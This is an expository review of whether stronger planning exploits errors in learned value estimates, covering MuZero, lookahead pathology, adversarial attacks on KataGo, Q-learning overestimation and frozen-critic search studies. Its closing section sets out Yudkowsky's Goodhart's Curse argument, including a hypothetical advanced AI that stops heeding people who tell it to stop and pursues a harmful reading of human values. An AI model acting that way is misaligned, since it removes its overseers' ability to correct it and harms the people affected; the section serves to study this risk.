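When planning in a two-player game, the program picks moves for the opponent that are good for the opponent. When the planning budget runs out, it plays the move with the highest average value or the one it tried most often.

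In the basic version, called UCT, the bonus for a move is c√(log n/m). Here n is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, m is the number that went on to try this move, and c sets how much the program explores. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses a different bonus that includes a policy prior:

bonus = c × P × √n/(1 + m)

P is the probability that the policy prior gives to the move. Suppose this probability is 0.1% and the program has not tried the move yet. With the usual settings, the move's bonus is about 0.01 after 100 simulations and about 0.17 after 10,000. If values run from 0 to 1, a search of 100 simulations will probably skip the move, while a search of 10,000 may well try it. A bigger budget therefore makes the search deeper and also broadens it to include moves with a low prior probability.

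The averaging in the third step partly protects against the optimizer's curse. If a move has had 100 simulations, a single overrated position contributes only a hundredth of the move's average. But the selection step sends more simulations towards moves that look good, so an error shared by a group of neighbouring positions can still steer the search towards them.

AlphaZero plans with the actual rules of its game, so its world model is exact. Its successor MuZero learns a world model, which predicts future rewards, values and policies instead of the next image on the screen. When MuZero plans, its errors can therefore come from the world model, the predicted rewards, the value function or the policy prior.

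### More simulations for trained MuZero agents

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the maze game Minipacman and three tasks with simulated bodies. During training, the agents used 150 simulations per move in Go and between 10 and 50 in the other tasks. The researchers then stopped training the agents and tested them with up to 625 simulations per move on every task except Go.

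With their usual number of simulations, MuZero agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agents without search. But with 625 simulations, they scored a median of 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. More simulations helped slightly in Sokoban and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, but lowered the score in Minipacman. They had no overall effect in the other tasks.

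Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the world model may have built up over longer plans. To test this, they replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator, which makes no mistakes. The score then tended to rise with the number of simulations in every task except the Atari game Hero. In Ms. Pacman it more than doubled, although the simulator also gave the agent information hidden from players, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. The perfect model removed most of the harm from extra search, but the median gain across tasks over the usual budget was only about 2 points.

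The harm was easier to see in unfamiliar surroundings. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 different mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, the reward rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, it did not start to fall until 3,125 simulations. That later fall must come from the value function, the policy prior or the search method itself, because the world model was exact. (More search is not the only way to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, found that simple changes to AlphaZero can improve its performance significantly in altered environments, even with a low planning budget.)

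Another test provides strong evidence against the value function. Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every move before it looks deeper and ignores the policy prior. The score collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the exact simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to look at the result of each one. An agent that did this and took the action with the highest estimated value did far worse than one that just followed its policy prior.

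The likely reason is that MuZero learns values from the positions it reaches in play. Few of these follow moves it rarely makes, so its estimates for those moves are less reliable, and some are much too high. Picking the highest of five such estimates is an almost pure case of the optimizer's curse. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses the same value function but runs most of its simulations on moves that the agent often makes.

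In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that more search harmed play only at much larger budgets. They trained one MuZero agent for each of five games, with 16 or 18 simulations per move. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), more simulations kept improving play. In Pong, the agent already achieved the best possible score, so the budget made no difference. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell only after the budget reached thousands of simulations, more than fifty times the number used in training.

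Guei and colleagues also measured how much averaging reduces the world model's errors. They compared value estimates for positions the model predicted many steps ahead with estimates for the real positions. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive positions were much more accurate than single estimates, because the model's errors went in both directions. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, because the errors mostly had the same sign. Their mathematical argument that search can tolerate an inaccurate model covers only errors that average out to zero, so it doesn't apply to a value function that consistently overrates certain positions.

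A larger search can also enter situations that could never occur in a real game. In Gomoku, MuZero's world model does not stop when someone has won, so the search can keep placing stones, and larger searches did this more often. Unfamiliar situations are a problem only if the agent also misjudges them, and here the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

These experiments come close to what the prediction requires, because the networks stayed fixed while search increased, and true value eventually fell in some games. The fall was small on familiar tasks, though, and usually came with far more search than was used in training. Hamrick and colleagues also found that too many simulations during training could do harm, but those agents also learned different networks, so the result is weaker evidence about search itself.

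### How the policy prior limits the damage

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested directly whether MuZero's model is less accurate for unlikely moves. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. The error was close to zero for very short sequences and grew with length. It was also larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

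They then removed the policy prior, so the search treated all moves as equally promising, and replaced the value function with random play inside the model. These changes left the world model and its predicted rewards as the main sources of error. This "free search" worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior restored, planning beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

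If the prior only saved time, running more simulations should make up for its absence. The gap between searching with and without the prior shrank as the number of simulations rose when the agent used the exact model, but it did not shrink quickly with the learned model. He and colleagues therefore looked at the futures the search considered in Cart Pole, and found that the model's predictions were more accurate for futures chosen with the help of the prior. The prior steers the search towards moves the agent already tends to make, which are the moves its model has learned most about.

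The prior works much like the KL penalty on language models. Both keep the system close to a policy whose consequences it can judge fairly well, and both fail if its estimates are badly wrong even near that policy. But the prior's bonus for an untried move grows with the number of simulations, so a large enough search will eventually try moves that a smaller one would have ignored. This may be part of why Hamrick and colleagues' agents did worse at high search budgets even with an exact simulator.

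### Lookahead pathology

More search can also lead to worse moves for reasons that have little to do with a wrong goal. Researchers call this lookahead pathology and first found it in minimax search. Minimax looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the best available move. Nau proved that, for an infinite class of games, the chance of a correct decision falls to that of a random choice as the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game. Almost everyone had believed that deeper search gave better decisions, as Nau noted in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982).

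In a simple model of a game, searching deeper makes a program's errors more common. Every turn offers two moves, every position is either won or lost for the player to move, and the values of neighbouring positions are independent. In the model, 61.8% of positions are won, the only share that stays the same from one turn to the next. A program that misjudges 5% of positions when it looks at them directly misjudges about 7% when it works backwards from positions two moves ahead, about 15% from six moves ahead, and about 27% from ten. To recognize a lost position, the program has to be right about both of the moves that lead out of it, so one mistake is enough to make the position look won. These mistakes accumulate because the same thing happens at every level of the search.

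Chess programs do not behave like this. Nau returned to the problem in 1983 with *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, part of a line of work that traced the difference to similarity between neighbouring positions. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead is still ahead after most moves. If neighbouring positions have related values, the search is not combining independent guesses, and the pathology can disappear. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought the explanations together. They found the effect strongest in games with many moves per turn, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation that distinguishes only a few levels of value. It was not widespread in real games, but it did occur in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah. Pathology can also occur without an opponent,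 as *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) notes.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem. They invented a family of games in which every position is a forced win for one side. If the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate, which ranges from 0, where no move is a mistake, to 1, where every move but one loses. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran between 10 and 100,000 simulations on each. To make the evaluation realistic, they drew its errors from those of the chess program Stockfish.

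At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mostly when there were many moves per turn and the search explored widely. At 0.5, it almost never happened. In some cases the program chose well with a tree of 100 positions but worse with one of 10,000.

They also proved that pathology can occur even if the evaluation is perfect. In the theorem, the critical rate is 1 and the exploration setting c is so high that the search spreads evenly over all moves. The following table gives the share of positions won for the program at different distances from the current position when each turn offers two moves, one winning and one losing.

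| Moves ahead | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

A perfect evaluation identifies the right choice after one move. But the search averages over all the positions it has examined, and most of them lie in the deepest rows of the tree, where the two sides look almost the same, so the averages for the two moves get closer as the tree grows. Eventually they are so close that the choice can depend on which positions in the last, unfinished row the search happens to have reached.

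The agent in this example has the right goal, an exact world model and a perfect value function. It plays worse with more planning because its search averages over mistakes that no good player would make. An agent whose performance falls as its planning budget grows therefore does not necessarily have a wrong goal, or even a wrong estimate.

The theorem applies only when c is very large. For a search of 100 positions, c must be at least about 330, whereas the textbook value is about 1.4. Nguyen and Ramanujan often saw the effect at much lower settings, but in games they had designed. Their chess measurements make simple extrapolation doubtful, because chess programs benefit from searching further even though the estimated critical rate was above 0.9 in roughly 40–50% of the positions sampled. They leave open whether the effect occurs in practice and advise users to plot performance against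 search budget before relying on a large search.

### Board games in which more search helps

Search with an imperfect evaluation has worked very well in chess and Go. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) traces this approach from Alan Turing's 1950 chess algorithm to Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at chess and Go. None of these programs had an exact value function, so their success suggests that small errors do not always make strong search harmful.

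*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives the cleanest measurements. Jones trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. An existing program can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure how far each agent was from perfect play, not just whether it beat other learned agents.

All the agents used 64 simulations per move in training. Jones then tested selected agents on the 9 × 9 board using 1 to 512 simulations per move. As the search grew, their strength rose slowly at first, then faster, and then levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out in its analysis of these data that the budget in training was the same throughout, so the whole difference comes from search during play. More search could also make up for less training, as an agent with ten times as much training needed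 only about a fifteenth of the computation during play to reach the same strength.

Jones found that an agent with twice as much training computation as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time. The same thing happens in a game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. The players in that game choose among their draws without error, so more draws always help. Jones says the match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the agents' errors had little effect on which strategy they chose.

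Two features of board games probably help. AlphaZero plans with the exact rules, which removes the error that caused much of the harm in the maze experiments. A deeper search also often gets closer to the end of the game, where the outcome is easier to judge and eventually certain. But exact rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the Go and Gomoku agents of Guei and colleagues had to learn their world models and also improved with more search. Guei and colleagues found that these models were more accurate than those for Atari games, perhaps because a board is visually simpler than a video game.

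The Hex results are also limited because the largest search was only eight times the size of the one used in training, while the Atari agents started to decline at much larger multiples. A program can also improve against ordinary opponents and still have serious weaknesses that those opponents never find.

### Weaknesses that adversaries found in Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, only in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. With about 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo, the adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, and then to surround and capture the ring.

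The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. As a planning agent, it has a score near the maximum by its own estimate, while the true value is a loss. One member of the team learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

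These defeats became rarer as KataGo searched more, whereas they should have become more common if its own search were looking for errors to exploit. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search, and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. At a million simulations the adversary won 82%, and at ten million 72%. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

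KataGo's developer then added positions with rings to its training, and researchers tried other defences. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against the improved programs. They also built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, in case KataGo's older design was at fault.

| Program | Simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
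|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with training on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% |

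The programs faced different adversaries, so only figures for the same program are directly comparable. For both programs that the table lists at several search budgets, more search reduced the losses. How much it helped depended on the attack. Against the program with nine rounds of defence, one new adversary won 81% of games when the program used 512 simulations, but at most 4% when it used 4,096. Other attacks still worked at more than a hundred times the 512-simulation budget. Wang and colleagues conclude that search improves robustness but cannot provide it alone.

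Search helps here because it may find the capture of the ring before it happens and correct the value estimate. It often fails because the capture is many moves ahead, and the value function and policy prior direct little of the search towards it. The adversary selects for KataGo's errors by steering the game towards them. For an agent in the real world, this means that other people or systems may find the mistakes in its value estimates even if its own planning does not.

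The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 simulations of its own, and more may have made it play worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that its strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that the adversary planned as though KataGo did not search, so longer plans relied more on wrong predictions of KataGo's moves.

### How training on search results removes errors

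The strongest explanation for why search rarely exploits these programs' errors is that search already exploited them during training. KataGo, like AlphaZero, plays games against itself, using tree search to choose the moves. Its policy prior then learns to imitate the search's choices, and its value function learns to predict who won.

If the value function overrates a position, the search favours moves that lead to it, so the program plays towards it and often loses. Training on those losses lowers the estimate, so overestimates tend to be corrected. Underestimates tend to last longer, because the program seldom plays a good move that it underrates and so learns little about it. Self-play should therefore reduce overestimation more than it reduces missed opportunities.

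The policy prior also learns much of what the search finds. Hamrick and colleagues compared versions of MuZero on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the full system scores 100. A version that mostly did without deep planning had a median score of 46.7. When the agent used search in training but not in the final test, it scored 90.3, so the network had already absorbed most of the benefit of search. That leaves less for extra search to add, which may be one reason why large search budgets helped so little.

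This correction works only for positions that the program meets in training. When the search budget at test time is many times larger than in training, the search can reach moves that it never tried before, so nothing has corrected the value estimates there. The results for MuZero on new mazes fit this account, as does the late decline in Atari games.

Self-play can also fail to correct a mistake that both players share, which can explain the weakness with rings. If both players misjudge a ring in the same way, neither attacks it, and the player who built it goes on to win, which confirms the wrong estimate. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness because changing the type of network did not remove it. Researchers can reduce the problem by starting some games from positions that the program would not reach on its own. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient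 Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes one such method, Go-Exploit, which learned from fewer games and became stronger than ordinary AlphaZero at Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go. KataGo's training on rings used the same idea, at first in 0.08% of its games. This training made the program nearly immune to the original adversary, but not to later ones that built slightly different rings.

These findings all depend on the final result of each game being scored correctly. When KataGo loses a game, the loss is recorded under the rules and can correct a value function that predicted a win. The warehouse robot that cannot see hairline cracks would get no such correction, and practice would only teach it to predict its faulty reward more accurately. The success of search in chess, Go and Hex is therefore good evidence about errors in value estimates, but much weaker evidence about errors in goals.

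## Reinforcement learning agents that exploit errors in their own value estimates

KataGo and AlphaZero learn values from the final results of games, so wins and losses keep correcting their estimates. Many other agents learn values mainly from their own earlier estimates. When those estimates are too high, so are the agent's training targets, and its errors can grow even when the reward is correct.

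### Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

Q-learning gives each action a in each situation s a value Q(s, a). This estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step, the agent moves the value of the action it took towards a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Because of this maximum, the optimizer's curse enters every update, as Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out. Suppose n actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of

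ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If five actions are all worth 0 and their estimates are off by up to 1 in either direction, the highest estimate averages 0.67. With a γ of 0.99, the target is then too high by 0.66 on average, even though the errors themselves average zero.

The overestimate is largest when all the actions are equally good, and it disappears when one action is so much better than the rest that errors cannot make another look best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected less overestimation in games, where often only a few moves are good, than in navigation, where many movements are about equally useful. This may be another reason why search did so little harm in board games.

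Random rewards can also make an agent overestimate its values, even when it stores them in an exact table. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulated a roulette player that could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best choice is to walk away, which is worth $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with a common learning-rate setting valued every bet at more than $22.

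Van Hasselt's remedy uses two sets of estimates learned from separate experience. The agent picks the action that looks best in one set and takes its value from the other. An action that looks good by luck in the first set is not especially likely to look good in the second, so the systematic overestimate disappears, although the method sometimes underestimates instead.

### How the error spreads to earlier situations

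In bootstrapping, an agent trains one value estimate on another. This saves the agent from waiting for the end of a task, but it also passes errors back to earlier steps. Suppose the situation with five worthless actions comes at the end of a long series of similar ones, every estimate has a fresh error of up to 1, and the agent discounts future value by 1% per step. One step earlier, the agent starts from values already 0.66 too high, and taking the maximum adds another 0.67, so after discounting, the new target is 1.31 too high. The overestimate is 6.3 after ten such steps and 42 after a hundred, and it eventually approaches 66.

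Thrun and Schwartz also found overestimated values in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With one of the less successful types of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, even though no situation could be worth more than 1. They calculated that, under unfavourable assumptions, Q-learning can be expected to fail on a task that takes 60 steps with five actions at each if the errors can exceed 0.0094, which is less than 1% of the final reward.

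Robots usually have too many possible motor commands to compare one by one, so a second network, the policy, learns to output the command that the value function rates highest. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) describes the resulting feedback loop. If the value function overrates a bad action, the policy learns to choose it, and the next value update then relies on the same overrated action. In the paper's tests on simulated hopping and walking robots, the value estimates were clearly higher than the returns the policy earned.

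"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" introduces TD3, an agent that learns two value functions and uses the lower of the two estimates in its targets. This can make the targets too low, but the paper argues that underestimates do less harm than overestimates, because the policy avoids underestimated actions and their values seldom spread to other estimates.

### Agents that cannot test their estimates

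When an agent learns from a fixed dataset and overestimates the value of an action missing from it, the policy learns to prefer that action, and the agent cannot correct the estimate by trying it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the error in such estimates extrapolation error. The estimates can be too high or too low, but an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overestimated.

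The effect appeared in pairs of agents that used the same algorithm to control a simulated hopping robot. Both agents learned from the same stream of experience, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The quality of the data didn't prevent this, because the agent's errors concerned actions outside the data.

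Their remedy restricts the agent to actions that resemble those in the dataset, much as the policy prior does in tree search.

### What happened when MR.Q began to search

Adding search to an agent can create the same problem, even if the agent keeps collecting new experience. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) started with MR.Q, an agent whose policy network chooses actions without planning. MR.Q learns to predict the results of its actions, but only to form a useful internal description of each situation.

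The researchers let the agent plan with these predictions instead. At each step, the search scored each of 512 three-action sequences by adding its predicted rewards to the value function's estimate of the final situation. It then drew new sequences around the best 64 and scored those, for six rounds in all. The agent carried out the first action of one of the best sequences, then planned again.

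The table gives average scores after a million steps of training. On the Gym tasks, which use simulated robots, scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and TD3 gets 1. Scores on the other tasks are points divided by 1,000. The last two columns show a modified agent, MRS.Q, first with ten value functions and then with two.

| Tasks | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q, ten value functions | MRS.Q, two value functions |
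|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

Search more than halved MR.Q's score on Gym. The worst case was Walker2d, a task with a two-legged walking robot, where the score fell from 6,039 to 169. Chang and colleagues closely examined 17 Gym and Control Suite tasks, and search helped in only one of them, Ant, which has a four-legged robot.

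A poor world model would be the obvious explanation, so they compared MR.Q with TD-MPC2, an agent with a similar design that uses the same kind of search. MR.Q predicted the next situation more accurately on most of the 17 tasks. Yet search improved TD-MPC2's score on 11 of the 12 Control Suite tasks in the comparison and lowered MR.Q's on all 12. (On Gym, TD-MPC2 also did better without search in four of the five tasks.)

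The value estimates better indicated where search did harm. Chang and colleagues reset the simulator to situations the agents had met, had them play to the end 100 times, and compared the average return with the estimate. Search made MR.Q overestimate in nearly every task, with the least overestimation in Ant. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but still a lot in the five tasks where it did better without search.

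Their explanation involves the training data as much as the search. MR.Q's value function learns from targets of the form r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the policy network would take next. Without search, the agent usually takes that action or one close to it, so its experience shows whether the estimated value is too high. With search, it often takes a different action, so the targets depend on actions it rarely tries, much as they do for an agent trained on a fixed dataset. Using search to compute the targets as well would remove the mismatch, but it would take 256 searches for each training update.

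### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Overestimation and poor scores could be correlated because something else, such as unstable training, causes both. Chang and colleagues therefore changed the estimates directly. MRS.Q has ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in its training targets and to score plans.

The lowest of the ten value functions' estimates is high only if all ten are high. If their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate averages about 1.5 below the true value. For a familiar action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest averages only about 0.15 below. The agent therefore subtracts the most from the actions it knows least about, which can change its choices.

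With ten value functions, the agent scored 1.54 on Gym. It scored 0.63 less with two and 0.37 less with five, while increasing the number from ten to twenty made little difference. Extra networks alone don't explain the improvement, because the agent scored 0.49 less when the researchers kept all ten but used the lower estimate from two picked at random.

They also tested an agent that trained on the lowest of the ten estimates but scored its plans with their average. They report in their summary that this lowered the score on Gym by 0.33, but the drop calculated from their individual task scores is 0.72. With either figure, pessimism also seems to matter when the search chooses between plans.

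These comparisons are much stronger evidence than the correlation. The researchers varied how pessimistically the agent combined its estimates, kept the search procedure and the rest of its design the same, and the score changed in the direction their explanation predicts. MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in its exploration noise and two other settings, but the comparison between ten value functions and two holds those constant. Using the lowest of ten estimates also helped another agent, TD-MPC2, though by less, raising its average on each of the four groups of tasks by between 0.02 and 0.11.

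Pessimism made search safe on Gym, but it is less clear that it made search useful. The agent scored 1.54 with search and 1.46 without it, a difference small enough to be chance, and on the Control Suite the agent without search still did slightly better. The gains over MR.Q on HumanoidBench are large, but the comparisons don't include an agent with ten value functions and no search, so some of the gains may come from better training rather than from search.

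The tasks in which the humanoid robot has hands don't fit the simple account. Plain search raised MR.Q's score on these tasks from 0.31 to 0.38, perhaps because the policy network was so weak that even a misguided search could improve on it. In the running task with hands, the score rose from 44 to 272. MRS.Q with two value functions scored about 0.18 on the tasks with hands, below MR.Q with plain search, so the other settings must also matter.

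The study has a more basic limitation as a test of the prediction about stronger search. Chang and colleagues only switched search on or off, so a small amount of search might have done as much harm as a large amount, or no harm at all. Because they retrained the agent each time, the agents with and without search learned from different data and ended up with different value functions. The reward was also correct throughout. Taking the lowest estimate would not protect against a wrong reward, because all ten value functions would share the error.

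### Search that fails with perfect values

Chang and colleagues also give an example in which search fails even though the agent knows exactly what each action leads to and what every situation is worth. The agent moves along a chain of situations with a reward at the end. At each step, one action moves it forward, and every other action sends it to a dead end where it can never get a reward. The agent searches by drawing random sequences of actions and picking the one with the highest value.

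A sequence has a value above zero only if every action in it is right. With ten possible actions per step and 1,000 random sequences, the chance that at least one sequence is entirely right is 63% for sequences of three actions, but about one in ten million for sequences of ten. The agent would have done better by looking one step ahead and taking the action with the highest value.

Looking further ahead ruins the result here, but there is no overestimation gap, because the agent correctly values every sequence it has drawn at zero. None of the other options it considered is better than the one it chose. The agent needs more sequences or better suggestions, and a more accurate goal would not help. As with lookahead pathology, a falling score is weak evidence that an agent is exploiting its errors, unless its own estimate of the chosen plan stays high or rises.

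### More search against frozen networks

Some studies from 2026 avoid the main weakness of on-or-off comparisons by freezing the networks and varying only how hard the agent searches. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, found a case where true value falls as the agent searches harder. In a simple task, an agent moves a point towards a goal in a plane, and the true value of a move is minus the remaining distance. The training data contained only short moves, but the candidate moves at test time also included longer ones. The agent drew up to 256 candidates and took the one that a frozen scoring network, or critic, rated highest.

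Three of the four critics Singh tested used contrastive scores, which come from training a network to distinguish goals the agent later reached from unrelated goals. As the number of candidate moves grew, the chosen moves had higher scores but lower true values. With 256 candidates, moves chosen using the standard contrastive critic fell short of the best available move by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.57 for random choices. In 94% of cases, the move chosen using this critic was longer than any in its training data. With a critic trained on the same data to predict value, the shortfall was only 0.08.

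This is close to a case of an approximately correct objective failing under selection. Singh notes that the standard contrastive score would rank the moves correctly if training were perfect, so the harm came from imperfect learning. The effect was much weaker in a simulated maze, where Singh let each critic choose one action and then had the same policy take over. The standard contrastive critic still did slightly better there than a random choice.

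In other frozen systems, more search clearly helps. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block into position. When the robot planned once per attempt, a wider search using the same score raised its success rate from 12.5% to 67.4%. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes robots that use a learned critic to choose among sampled actions. Their average success was highest with 32 candidates, the largest number tested, but only slightly higher than with 8.

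The benefit of more search can also depend on the search's target. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) reports block-pushing experiments in which planners with frozen world models ran between 1 and 30 rounds of search. Going from 1 round to 30 raised success only from 1.6% to 2.3% when the planners aimed directly at the correct final goal, but from 3.9% to 52.3% when they aimed at a learned substitute.

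A planner can also search by repeatedly adjusting a plan instead of drawing many candidates. At each step, it calculates which small changes to the actions would most improve the predicted result and makes them. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of gradient search on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner used a frozen world model and tried to minimize the predicted distance to a target. They then ran the plans in the simulator from 720 saved situations.

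| Gradient steps | Actual distance to the target after the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the actual and predicted distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Almost all the real improvement came in the first ten steps. After that, the planner was mostly finding plans whose value the world model overestimated. The actual result got only slightly worse.

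Gradient search can exploit errors that would not affect a choice between a few given plans. It follows the slope of the predicted score, and part of that slope comes from the error. Even a small error can have a steep slope, and the planner then changes the actions in ways that increase the error.

Liu and colleagues found a clear sign of this when they used the same frozen model to pick the best of eight plans. Among plans recorded in the training data, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Among plans that had already gone through a full gradient search, it succeeded 12% of the time, because the search had already optimized the score and left it no longer useful for telling the plans apart. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* similarly reports that choosing the final plan by score makes little difference after a wide search.

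They then trained another network to propose plans that resemble recorded behaviour. Picking the best of 100 proposals, without any gradient steps, left an actual distance of 20.2, which was better than any amount of gradient search in the table. Adding a few gradient steps helped more, as long as a penalty kept the plans close to the original proposals. On complete maze tasks, two steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, while twenty steps raised it to 90.7%.

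In these maze experiments, the researchers chose a distance as the objective, so the exploitable errors were in the world model. Gentle gradient search can also help when the objective is a learned value function. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) used the gradients of a frozen critic to train a small network that adjusts the actions of existing robot policies to increase their estimated value. Their method penalizes large departures from the original policy's actions, and it improved every policy they tested.

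## Whether learned agents search against their own goals

In most experiments so far, engineers wrote the search and built it to favour whatever scores highest. An agent that learned to plan during training may not work like that. The prediction that errors grow with stronger search assumes that the agent judges plans with an imperfect evaluation, that its search reaches plans the evaluation badly overrates, and that it acts on the plan with the highest score. Most people accept that the evaluation will be imperfect, but they disagree about whether a capable agent would search for the evaluation's errors.

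### The argument that strong search finds errors

Yudkowsky argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that the optimizer's curse also applies to a powerful agent that maximizes an approximation of human values. Picking the option with the highest score already favours overestimates, so the agent doesn't have to dislike human values or look for mistakes.

The effect is worst when the agent evaluates bad options less reliably than good ones. Suppose good options are worth 10 and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2, while bad options are worth −20 and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of 100. If the agent compares one good option with one bad one, it picks the bad one 38% of the time, and its choice is worth −1.5 on average. In Yudkowsky's own example, which has five of each, it picks a bad one about 90% of the time, and its choice is worth −17 on average.

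A learned agent that compares only three or four complete plans before it acts may still choose one that it badly overrates. Yudkowsky points out that selection can also be implicit. If training has shaped a network to propose plans that score well, much of the selection happens before the comparison begins, and three plans from such a network could be more overrated than the best of a thousand random ones.

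Where the options come from can therefore matter as much as how many there are. Suppose a committee uses a checklist to choose between detailed designs for a future society. A design made only to satisfy the checklist will usually score higher than one that must also make people's lives good. Now suppose the committee considers 25 yes-or-no decisions about real policies. These lead to about 34 million possible futures, none of them designed to pass the checklist. Picking the highest-scoring future is probably much safer than picking from a handful of designs that someone optimized to score well, as long as none of the 25 decisions hands control to another strong optimizer.

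One proposed safeguard is to make the agent treat its goal as an estimate of a target it is still learning about, and avoid options it is unsure of. Yudkowsky objects that people can define the target itself wrongly. In one example, the target depends in some technical way on what human brains want. A young AI is unsure what that is, so it listens when people tell it to stop. A more advanced AI scans a brain and concludes that feeding people heroin fits the definition best. Because it is no longer uncertain, it learns nothing new from their protests, so the safeguard stops working as the AI becomes more capable.

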